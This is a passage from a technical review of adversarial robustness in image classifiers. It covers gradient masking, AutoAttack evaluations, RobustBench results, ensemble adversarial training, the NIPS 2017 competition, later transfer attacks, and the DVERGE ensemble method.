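The agreement between PGD runs does not rule out masking, because misleading gradients would also produce similar losses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner included PGD training in their 2018 study of nine defences. They traced masking to three causes: operations without a useful derivative, randomness in the defence, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PGD training was one of two defences in which they found no masking. It showed none of their warning signs, and their attacks left the CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy at about 8/255, in line with the original result. But they noted that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet and that training on one type of perturbation gave limited protection against others.

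Passing these tests does not prove that a defence is free of gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) examined two later defences that generally passed them and still found reason to suspect masking. Another useful test is to remove the budget, so that the attacker can change a picture without limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found that accuracy did not fall to zero for a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation, which also did far worse under strong attacks than under FGSM.

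Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary PGD and with a gradient-free version that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. The networks kept 42–53% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53–65% under the gradient-free version, as one would expect if their gradients are informative. This evidence is modest because, in the setup the paper describes, ordinary PGD had 50 steps and five starting points, while the gradient-free version had ten steps and one starting point.

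Since 2020, most researchers have used AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). A picture counts as robust only if it withstands all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary classification loss and the other using a loss that stays informative when the network is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients. It alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

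Combining the attacks matters because each one fails on some networks. In 21 of 49 evaluations of published defences, the PGD version with the ordinary loss reduced accuracy below what the defence's designers had reported. The version with the other loss did so in 45. Accuracy was up to 89 points higher under the ordinary-loss version than under the best attack, and up to 70 points higher under Square. Under the other PGD version, it was never more than 12 points higher.

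### Current robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 entries in July 2026. The newest was from 2024, so a better network may exist elsewhere. The table gives the top entries and a 2025 vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues).

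| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three leaderboard entries use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which is added after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This could hide gradients as well as block perturbations, so *MeanSparse* also tests an attack designed to take the method into account. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, that attack reduced the benefit but did not remove it. It is reassuring that Wu and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the method.

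The progress since 2017 comes mainly from more training data rather than a better training attack. Wu and colleagues trained with ten steps on the network's own gradients, only three more than Mądry and colleagues. They followed TRADES, a variant of PGD training whose loss has one term for accuracy on clean pictures and another for keeping the network's output stable under perturbation. In a shorter experiment, a smaller transformer trained on the original CIFAR-10 pictures alone reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training pictures came from an image generator, it reached 73.8%. The network in the table also trained for 10,000 epochs. At the speed they report, this would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI processors, if an epoch means 50,000 pictures, as is usual for CIFAR-10.

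On ImageNet, training against even a three-step attack can make a network robust to stronger ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four networks trained on three-step PGD with ε at 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, these kept 46.5–63.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.2–62.3% under AutoAttack. A network that had learned only to weaken the three-step attack would have lost far more accuracy under the 100-step one. But the ε here is only a quarter of the 16/255 at which the ImageNet networks of 2016 and 2017 failed, and a gradient predicts the loss more accurately over a shorter distance.

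Further gains may be limited. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and projected that some adversarial pictures would remain misclassified however much data and computation went into training. People also failed to recognize many of the pictures its best network got wrong. A change of 8/255 to a picture of 32 × 32 pixels can apparently destroy some of the evidence for the correct label, in which case the misclassification doesn't really reflect a flaw in the network.

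Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### What a robust accuracy covers

No transfer attack can push a network's accuracy below its true worst case for the same perturbation budget, but an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on that worst case. If a transfer attack took the leading CIFAR-10 network below its AutoAttack score of 75.28% at 8/255, it would show that AutoAttack had missed some perturbations that fool the network.

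The protection weakens quickly as perturbations exceed the training budget. *Defense That Attacks*, by Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, reports white-box results for ImageNet networks trained with ε at 2/255. The eight networks later used as targets for transfer attacks averaged 36.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 2/255 and 10.1% at 5/255.

The protection also does not extend reliably to other types of change. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255 per value, and it kept 45.81% accuracy under that limit. Accuracy fell to 8.05% when they instead limited the sum of all the changes to 12, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. This total is much smaller than the roughly 96 that comes from changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, but it lets an attacker change a dozen values from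 one extreme to the other. A network trained on both types of change kept 40.84% accuracy under the per-value limit and 52.15% under the limit on the sum. The weakness therefore came from what the first network had trained on, and removing most of it lowered accuracy under the original limit by about five points.

Reznik and colleagues tested their four robust ImageNet networks on a task further from the training objective. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each network predicted answers no better than chance (48.6–51.3%) on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. These pictures are not small perturbations of a photograph, so the result does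 not contradict the networks' AutoAttack scores, but it does show that those scores measure a narrow property.

### Attacks between adversarially trained networks

A recent claim is that attacks made on one robust network transfer well to other robust networks. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures and collected an undefended version of each. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as sources and eight large ones as targets. The attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the picture and carries momentum between steps, which helps it transfer. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε at 16/255.

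| Target networks | Clean pictures | Attacks from undefended networks | Attacks from adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.3% | 32.88% | 26.58% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 13.16% |

The 13.16% accuracy doesn't by itself show that adversarial training fails against transfer attacks, because the test budget of 16/255 was eight times the training budget of 2/255. The targets' accuracy had already fallen to 10.1% under white-box PGD attacks at 5/255, and a budget of 16/255 allows all of those perturbations too. The transferred attack therefore did slightly less damage than a white-box attack with less than a third of its budget. The table shows no case of a transferred attack beating a white-box attack with the same budget, which is the pattern that revealed the weakness of the 2017 networks.

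Awad and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which processes each batch several times (four here) and uses every backward pass both to update the weights and to take one attack step. This takes less compute than PGD training, but the perturbation has only a few steps to develop while the weights keep changing. Poor inner maximization could therefore have been another explanation, but the white-box results show no sign of a collapse. Accuracy under 20-step PGD declined smoothly with the budget, from 20–41% at 2/255 to 3–13% at 5/255. The networks were robust, but only weakly, and they were tested far outside the range they were trained for.

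Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, criticize the common use of 16/255 for this purpose, because a perturbation that large can damage a picture's content and so lower the accuracy of many networks that share no particular weakness. Their main test uses 4/255, with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench and 500 pictures that every network in the comparison classified correctly. Ten-step PGD computed on the target itself succeeded on 14.2–42.0% of the pictures, depending on the network. When computed on one of the other three networks, it succeeded on 1.4–13.6%, with an average of 5.8%. For every target, the white-box attack succeeded at least three times as often as the best transferred attack.

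The paper's title, which continues "One Breach Exposes the Family", suggests a much larger problem than an average of 5.8%. The paper's most alarming figure, a transfer success rate of 80.4%, is for defences that clean a picture before passing it to an undefended classifier, without any adversarial training. Choosing pictures that are easy for all the networks may also have kept the 5.8% low.

Still, both studies found that robust networks were better sources of attacks on robust targets. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, the budget and the targets were the same in both columns, so the size of the perturbation alone cannot explain the gap between 48.09% and 13.16%. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, perturbations from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures, while those from robust networks of other architectures fooled it on about 7%. The same pattern appeared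 in 2017, when attacks from a second PGD-trained copy lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by 23 points, while attacks from an undefended copy lowered it by one.

This is probably because robust networks rely on similar features. Perturbations from an undefended network mostly reverse non-robust features, which a robust network has learned to ignore. An attack has to alter robust features to fool a robust source, and another robust network probably depends on the same ones. Awad and colleagues found that their robust DenseNet identified an ostrich by its head, body and legs, while the undefended version relied more on feather texture and background. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped the parts of each picture that a network was sensitive to. These maps agreed between robust networks of different architectures but hardly at all between undefended ones.

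This failure differs from the one Tramèr and colleagues discovered. Their Step-LL-trained networks were poor sources of adversarial examples because training had turned the gradients away from harmful directions. The gradients of PGD-trained networks do point towards harmful directions, which makes these networks strong sources and makes white-box tests of them informative.

It also helps an attacker who has no access to the target's parameters. If the attacker suspects that the target uses adversarial training, computing the attack on a public robust network will work better than computing it on an undefended one. A defender who tests only with attacks computed on undefended networks will overestimate the system's resistance.

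### Masking that survives multi-step training

Multi-step training can still reach a degenerate minimum, especially with few steps. A few large steps can jump over a narrow bend in the loss surface, as they did on the kinked model. Pan's collapsed network still resisted a three-step attack. Variants of the training loss can add to the risk. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings, even though TRADES trains on a multi-step attack.

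In an extreme case, Boytsov and colleagues placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained only the front network on PGD examples. They used a learning rate of around one millionth for at most one pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 with this front network kept its clean accuracy of 91% and appeared to reach 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts. When they computed the attack's gradients as if the front network were absent, accuracy fell to 0%. The front network hardly altered the images, so the combined network was as easy to fool as before. The training had distorted its gradients, even though every operation was differentiable and the training attack was PGD.

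This case fits the degenerate-minimum account well. With the classifier frozen and the learning rate so low, training the front part could do little to make the whole network robust, and distorting the loss surface was an easier way to reduce the training loss. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary PGD training, in which all the weights can change over many epochs. But it shows that training against a multi-step attack on the model's own gradients can still result in gradient masking.

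Researchers often test for gradient masking by checking that a black-box attack such as Square does less damage than white-box attacks. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), for example, uses this comparison to conclude that its own gradients are sound and that two rival methods mask theirs. The check would have caught the masking in Boytsov and colleagues' single network, whose accuracy Square reduced to 1%. They then built an ensemble of three such networks that picks one at random for each query. The table shows a version whose networks were adversarially trained at 2/255. The attacks used perturbations of 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

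| Attack | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifiers without the front part | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Square reveals the masking in the single network immediately, but it lowers the ensemble's accuracy by only another 1.6 points, which is within the sampling error. A tester would therefore conclude that the gradient attacks were strong enough. The ensemble's apparent accuracy of 90.8% is well above that of any model on RobustBench, but its real accuracy is at most 18.2%.

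Square probably fails here because it chooses which changes to keep by comparing the loss before and after each one. If each query may go to a different network, much of the difference in loss comes from the switch between networks. Boytsov and colleagues' results for undefended networks support this. A random ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s kept 76% accuracy under Square but only 2% under plain PGD. A black-box attack can therefore do poorly because it is unsuited to the model, so a weak result alone doesn't show whether the gradients are sound.

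RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so randomization cannot explain its leading scores. But black-box tests can also overestimate the robustness of non-randomized networks. *RobustBench* (2020) describes one defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Running the black-box Square attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%.

Two other tests did expose the masking in Boytsov and colleagues' networks. Accuracy stayed above zero even when the attack was allowed to change the input without limit, whereas an effective attack would have reduced it to zero. Perturbations computed on the bare classifiers were also almost as effective against the masked networks. AutoAttack contains no transfer attack, so anyone who relies on its score has to run that test separately, using source networks whose gradients the defence has not distorted.

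## Ensemble adversarial training: taking perturbations from fixed models

Perturbations from other networks can expose gradient masking in a trained classifier, and they can also serve as training data. Tramèr and colleagues used them this way in a defence called ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its training perturbations from fixed, already trained networks. Despite its name, the method produces a single network. Tramèr and colleagues wanted that network to withstand transfer attacks, but did not expect it to withstand strong white-box attacks.

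### The procedure

Before training starts, the researcher chooses one or more pre-trained networks and freezes their parameters. Training then repeats four steps for each batch of pictures:

1. The program picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
2. It computes Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the pictures in the batch.
3. It replaces those pictures with their altered versions and leaves the other half clean.
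4. It computes the learner's loss on the whole batch and updates only the learner's parameters.

Suppose there are n sources, counting the learner. Over many batches, the average loss on the altered pictures is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[L\big(\theta,\,x^{\text{LL}}(\theta),\,y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}L\big(\theta,\,x^{\text{LL}}(\theta_i),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the learner's parameters, θ<sub>i</sub> for those of frozen network i, and x<sup>LL</sup>(·) for the picture that Step-LL produces from a network with the given parameters. Only in the first term does θ affect the altered picture as well as its label. The learner can still weaken that attack, but the frozen networks produce the same pictures whatever it does, so it can lower the other terms only by classifying those pictures better.

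Frozen sources can also save computation. A frozen network always gives the same perturbation for a given image, so the perturbation can be computed once and stored. Then only the batches that use the model being trained as the source, one in n, need an extra forward-backward pass, whereas ordinary single-step adversarial training needs one for every batch.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory instead of using this shortcut, so they had to halve the number of images that each of their 50 machines processed at a time, from 32 to 16. Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for ordinary adversarial training. They attributed the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder adversarial examples.

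They had also considered training a second network to produce the perturbations, as Baluja and Fischer had suggested earlier in 2017. This generator alters clean pictures, and the two networks are trained together with opposing goals. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning, because one network could overpower the other and bring training to a similar degenerate minimum. If the classifier makes the generator ineffective, its training loss is again low because the perturbations are weak. Generators can also be used to attack networks that have already been trained. Tramèr and colleagues cite an early test of this, a 2018 study by Xiao and colleagues, in which ensemble-trained networks withstood generated perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than networks trained on multi-step attacks.

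### The theorem and its discrepancy term

Training on perturbations from a few frozen networks is useful only if it also makes the model robust to attacks from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues supported the claim that it does with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on data from some sources and then applied to data from another.

Here each source of data is an attack. Let 𝒜<sub>i</sub> be the distribution of pictures that come from drawing a picture at random, perturbing it with frozen network i and keeping its correct label. Let 𝒜* be the corresponding distribution for a future attacker. In words, the theorem states that a network which withstands the training attacks has bounded error on the future attack, as long as the future attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the training attacks. In symbols, with probability at least 1 − p, every network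 h in the class ℋ satisfies

$$\big|\hat R(h,\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}})-R(h,\mathcal{A}^*)\big|\;\le\;\text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}},\mathcal{A}^*)+2\,\text{Rad}_N(\mathcal{H})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the network's average loss on N training pictures, drawn equally from k training attacks, and its expected loss under the future attack. ℋ contains every network that the chosen architecture can represent. Rad<sub>N</sub> is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in ℋ can fit random labels. This term and the last one both shrink towards zero as N grows. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out the clean pictures and the learner's own perturbations, though Tramèr and colleagues note that including them is easy. The theorem does not require the future attack to stay within any perturbation budget.

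More training data does not shrink the discrepancy term. Its definition depends on how often two networks, u and v, give the same label to the same picture. Let a<sub>i</sub>(u, v) be this rate of agreement on pictures from training attack i, and a<sub>new</sub>(u, v) the rate on pictures from the future attack. Then:

$$\text{disc}_{\mathcal{H}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=1,\dots,k}\;\sup_{u,v\in\mathcal{H}}\big|a_i(u,v)-a_{\text{new}}(u,v)\big|$$

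The value for attack i is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of networks, and the discrepancy is the average of these values over the k training attacks.

Suppose one network in the class labels every altered picture correctly. Any other network's accuracy is then its rate of agreement with that network. If a trained network has 90% accuracy under each training attack and 30% under a future one, the discrepancy is at least 0.6. The theorem's upper bound on error under the future attack is then at least 70%, which is correct but gives the defender no protection. The guarantee is strong only when the future attack resembles the training attacks.

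For large networks, the discrepancy may be close to its maximum of 1. Label leaking showed that networks can recognize the pattern an attack leaves behind, so two sufficiently flexible networks could agree on every picture from a training attack but disagree on every picture from a different attack. In Tramèr and colleagues' more practical interpretation, the discrepancy is small if the order of networks from least to most robust is similar under the training attacks and the future attack. They considered stronger guarantees unattainable for ImageNet and relied on experiments.

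### Results on ImageNet

Three networks were trained with the new method. One Inception v3 took perturbations from two fixed models, an undefended Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. A second Inception v3 used those two and an Inception ResNet v2. The third network, an Inception ResNet v2, used an undefended Inception ResNet v2 and an Inception v3.

The tests used perturbations computed on three networks that were not used in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. Five types of attack, each run on the three networks separately and on all three together, gave 20 transfer attacks. The last column of the table gives the error rate on 10,000 images under the most damaging of the 20, with ε = 16/256.

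| Network | Training | Error on clean pictures | Error on its own Step-LL | Highest error on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
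| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The strongest transferred attack raised the undefended Inception v3's error by 29.2 percentage points over its clean error. The increase was 18.8 points after ordinary adversarial training and 10.4 points after training with perturbations from two fixed models. For Inception ResNet v2, the increases were 24.8, 14.7 and 6.8 points. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, using the fixed models therefore reduced the increase by nearly half for Inception v3 and by more than half for Inception ResNet v2.

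Ensemble adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, by 0.4 to 2.2 points compared with ordinary adversarial training. The networks became more vulnerable to their own Step-LL perturbations because they had trained on fewer of them. They were about as vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks as the ordinary adversarially trained Inception v3.

The transfer test was not very demanding. Its most damaging attacks were FGSM attacks, which closely resemble the Step-LL attack used in training, while the multi-step attacks transferred poorly. The held-out networks, another Inception and two more ResNets, also resembled the training sources. In the theorem's terms, the future attack was close to the training attacks. Using a smaller ε or other held-out networks made little difference.

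### Whether decoupling or diversity does the work

Adding frozen networks decouples part of the attack from the model being trained and also makes the perturbations more varied. The two Inception v3 versions help to separate these effects. Adding two frozen sources to ordinary adversarial training lowered the highest transferred error by 6.8 points. Adding a third lowered it by another 0.6 points, about what chance alone could produce, and raised the error on the model's own Step-LL perturbations by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from decoupling and that diversity adds a marginal one.

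Measurements support this conclusion, showing less gradient masking when the learner supplied a smaller share of its training perturbations. For Inception v3, the approximation ratio (the share of a multi-step attack's loss that Step-LL reaches) was 7% when the learner supplied all the perturbations, 13% when it supplied a third, and 18% when it supplied a quarter. The ratio for an undefended Inception v3 was 19%. With two frozen sources, Inception ResNet v2's ratio rose from 8% to 14%.

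These ratios also explain the weak white-box results. A robust network's ratio would be close to 100%, but ensemble adversarial training only brought the ratio back to roughly the level of an undefended network. The gradients were informative again, so an attacker with access to them could still find harmful perturbations. Two ordinary gradient steps also went back to doing more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, which is another sign that the gradients had improved.

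Even so, the ImageNet comparison cannot fully separate the two effects, because the smallest version already had two frozen sources with different architectures. The MNIST experiments included a cleaner test, in which the only frozen source was an undefended network with the learner's own architecture. The table shows the highest and average error over 12 transferred attacks (ε = 0.3), which Tramèr and colleagues computed on newly trained copies of all four architectures.

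| Architecture | Ordinary adversarial training | One frozen source | Three frozen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% (average 7.7%) | 6.6% (5.2%) | 6.5% (4.3%) |
| B | 8.9% (5.5%) | 6.8% (5.3%) | 8.8% (5.1%) |
| C | 29.3% (18.7%) | 17.2% (10.7%) | 14.5% (8.4%) |
| D | 32.5% (23.5%) | 38.6% (28.0%) | 29.8% (15.6%) |

For A and C, training with one frozen source model gave most of the reduction, which again supports the decoupling explanation. B uses input dropout and had little gradient masking to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

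With one frozen source, D's highest error rate rose from 32.5% to 38.6%, and its average error rose too. Three sources reduced the average to 15.6%, so for this architecture the benefit came from the diversity of the sources. Tramèr and colleagues did not explain the result. One plausible reason is that D is close to linear, so its own gradients had stayed fairly informative and it had less to gain from decoupling the perturbations from the model being trained. Perturbations from a single frozen copy may then have prepared D less well for other attacks than perturbations from D itself, which changed during training. Wong and colleagues later found that single-step training on MNIST can also vary greatly between runs, so the increase might not recur.

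C's results also show that one frozen source does not eliminate masking. C misclassified only 1.9% of digits with FGSM perturbations computed from its own gradients, but up to 17.2% of digits with perturbations transferred from other models. C still generated about half of its training perturbations, so it could still influence that half.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The research group Google Brain soon provided a harder test by organizing a public competition for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted programs that either altered pictures or classified them, and the organizers ran every attack against every defence. The attacks could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 pictures, the organizers drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or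 16 out of 255. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, included as a baseline, came first of 70 defences in the first development round, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for second place. The organizers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network's clean accuracy was 97.9%, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by an average of only 2.6 points.

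Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, which let other teams compute white-box attacks on it. Many also built their defences around it. The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one. The organizers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most, but this did not affect the ranking.

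| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoisers in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the picture, then the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The released network fell from first place to 56th at least partly because attacks improved from round to round and some now used the network's own gradients. The winning attack, for example, combined eight source networks, including the released one. The 1.9% is therefore mainly evidence of weakness against white-box attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had already reported. The averages make all the defences look strong because they include many weak attacks, especially those that aimed for a particular label, and some very small budgets.

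Tramèr and colleagues observed that defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, but the evidence for this is thin. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), two of the four networks behind the winning entry's denoisers were also ensemble-trained, yet the entry's lowest accuracy was only 11.8%. The released network alone did worst of the four defences in the table. The 53.6% is probably due in large part to the random changes, which attackers computing gradients on the released network had not prepared for.

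### Transfer attacks that overcame the defence

The team that won the defence track also won both attack tracks, using a method that Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe in detail. An ordinary iterated attack follows one network's gradient closely and can end at a local peak in the loss that other networks do not share. Their attack keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum:

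$$g^{t+1}=\mu\, g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{t+1}\big)$$

The momentum factor μ controls how much past gradients count. At 1, the value Dong, Liao and colleagues used, every gradient so far counts equally. Directions that persist from step to step build up, while those that keep changing cancel out. They compared crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the source networks as the training data and transfer as generalization, so using more source networks should also improve transfer. They averaged the networks' raw outputs and attacked the average.

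A momentum attack built on a single undefended model fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on at most 15.7% of images. Using six source models, two of them ensemble-trained, raised the rate to 23.3%, and to 40.3% against the Inception v3 trained with perturbations from three frozen models. Dong, Liao and colleagues described this as the first demonstration that black-box attacks could defeat ensemble-trained networks.

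*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) added random resizing and padding of the image before each gradient computation. The perturbation has to work on many versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on details of the source network. The runner-up in the competition had used the same operation as a defence. Combined with momentum, the attack fooled leading competition defences and baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

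Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, looked at why defended networks were still harder to fool. They mapped the parts of a picture that each network relied on. The maps were similar for undefended networks but different for defended ones, so a perturbation that targeted one undefended network's important regions could miss a defended network's. Their remedy was to find a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture. Because a small shift hardly changes a convolutional network's gradient, they could approximate this by blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel W:

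$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which blurs the gradient by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. They computed their attacks on four undefended networks with ε = 16/255 and measured how often the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 misclassified the results. Its error was 13.4% under FGSM, 32.8% with momentum, 45.9% with input diversity as well, and 78.0% with blurring added.

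Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed how the gradient passes back through the source network. Each block of a residual network adds a correction f(z) to its input z, which a skip connection carries past the correction. On the way back, the block multiplies the gradient by 1 + ∂f/∂z, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. Their attack multiplies ∂f/∂z by a number γ below 1, so more of the gradient comes through the skip connections. They believe this gradient carries more low-level information, which different networks share.

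This attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 77.8% of pictures when it used three residual networks as sources and the blurring from 2019. Tramèr and colleagues cite it in the final version of their paper, from April 2020, as the strongest attack to date, reducing their most robust model to 22% accuracy. Dong, Pang and colleagues had already fooled the same network about as often, but they used more sources, one of which shared the target's architecture.

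The final version adds that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to these attacks. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the size of the improvement depends on the attack. The table compares how often attacks from the same three sources fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 and the ensemble-trained one.

| Attack | Undefended | Ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 23.5% |
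| Momentum | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| Input diversity | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| Blurred gradient | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| Strongest combination reported for each network | 88.3% | 77.8% |

The ensemble-trained network's error was 30 to 37 points lower under the PGD, momentum and input-diversity attacks, but about nine points higher under the blurred attack. The attacks on the ensemble-trained network took 20 steps instead of 10, which may partly explain the reversal. If an attacker picks the most effective method for each network, the ensemble-trained network's error is still about ten points lower.

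The theorem offers no protection in this situation. If we use FGSM as a proxy for the training attacks, the ensemble-trained network's accuracy on them differed by about 65 points from its accuracy on the strongest attack of 2019. By the earlier argument, the discrepancy is at least about 0.65, as long as some network in the class labels all the pictures correctly. The frozen networks had stopped the learner from weakening its training attack, but that attack was still Step-LL, and attackers were by then using stronger ones. Frozen networks can also supply perturbations from stronger attacks, and a later defence, PubDef, trains on transfer attacks from publicly available models.

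Tramèr and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that their method gave "strong robustness" to black-box attacks. In the final version, they changed this to "stronger robustness" and noted that multi-step adversarial training, which had by then been applied to ImageNet, had superseded their results in both white-box and black-box settings.

Researchers still use the ensemble-trained networks to test new transfer attacks, for example in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025). *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) describes an attack computed on only two undefended Inception networks. It fooled the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks about 90% of the time and the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 82.5% of the time.

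The competition's winning denoiser has fared no better. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with a single ResNet-50 as the source, its error rate was 17.9% under the momentum attack and 98.1% under the strongest attack tested. The same change of attack raised an adversarially trained network's error rate much less, from 40.6% to 60.9%. That network misclassified almost 40% of pictures even under the weakest attacks, so it would probably have made many of its mistakes without any attack.

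## Diversified ensembles and training against public models

Ensemble adversarial training generates all its perturbations with a single-step attack and takes only some of them from frozen networks. Later defences moved further from the learner's own gradients in two ways. Some methods train several networks together so that a perturbation that fools one does not fool the others, then deploy them as an ensemble that averages their outputs. PubDef deploys a single network but takes every training perturbation from public models.

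### Members that train on one another's weaknesses

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features. PGD training makes a network stop using those features, which lowers its clean accuracy. DVERGE instead trains the members of an ensemble to rely on different non-robust features.

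For each batch, the program draws two sets of pictures. Let x be a picture from the first set, and x<sub>s</sub> one from the second, with label y<sub>s</sub>. The program picks a layer l of member j and looks for a picture close to x<sub>s</sub> that produces the same response in that layer as x does:

$$x'_j(x,x_s)=\underset{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\big\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

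Here f<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup> is the output of layer l in member j. Ten steps of PGD with momentum carry out the search. A person still sees x<sub>s</sub>, but member j tends to give the altered picture the label of x. Every other member i then trains to give it the label that a person would:

$$\min_{\theta_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i} L\big(\theta_i,\;x'_j(x,x_s),\;y_s\big)$$

All the members take one such step for each batch, and the layer changes at random from epoch to epoch.

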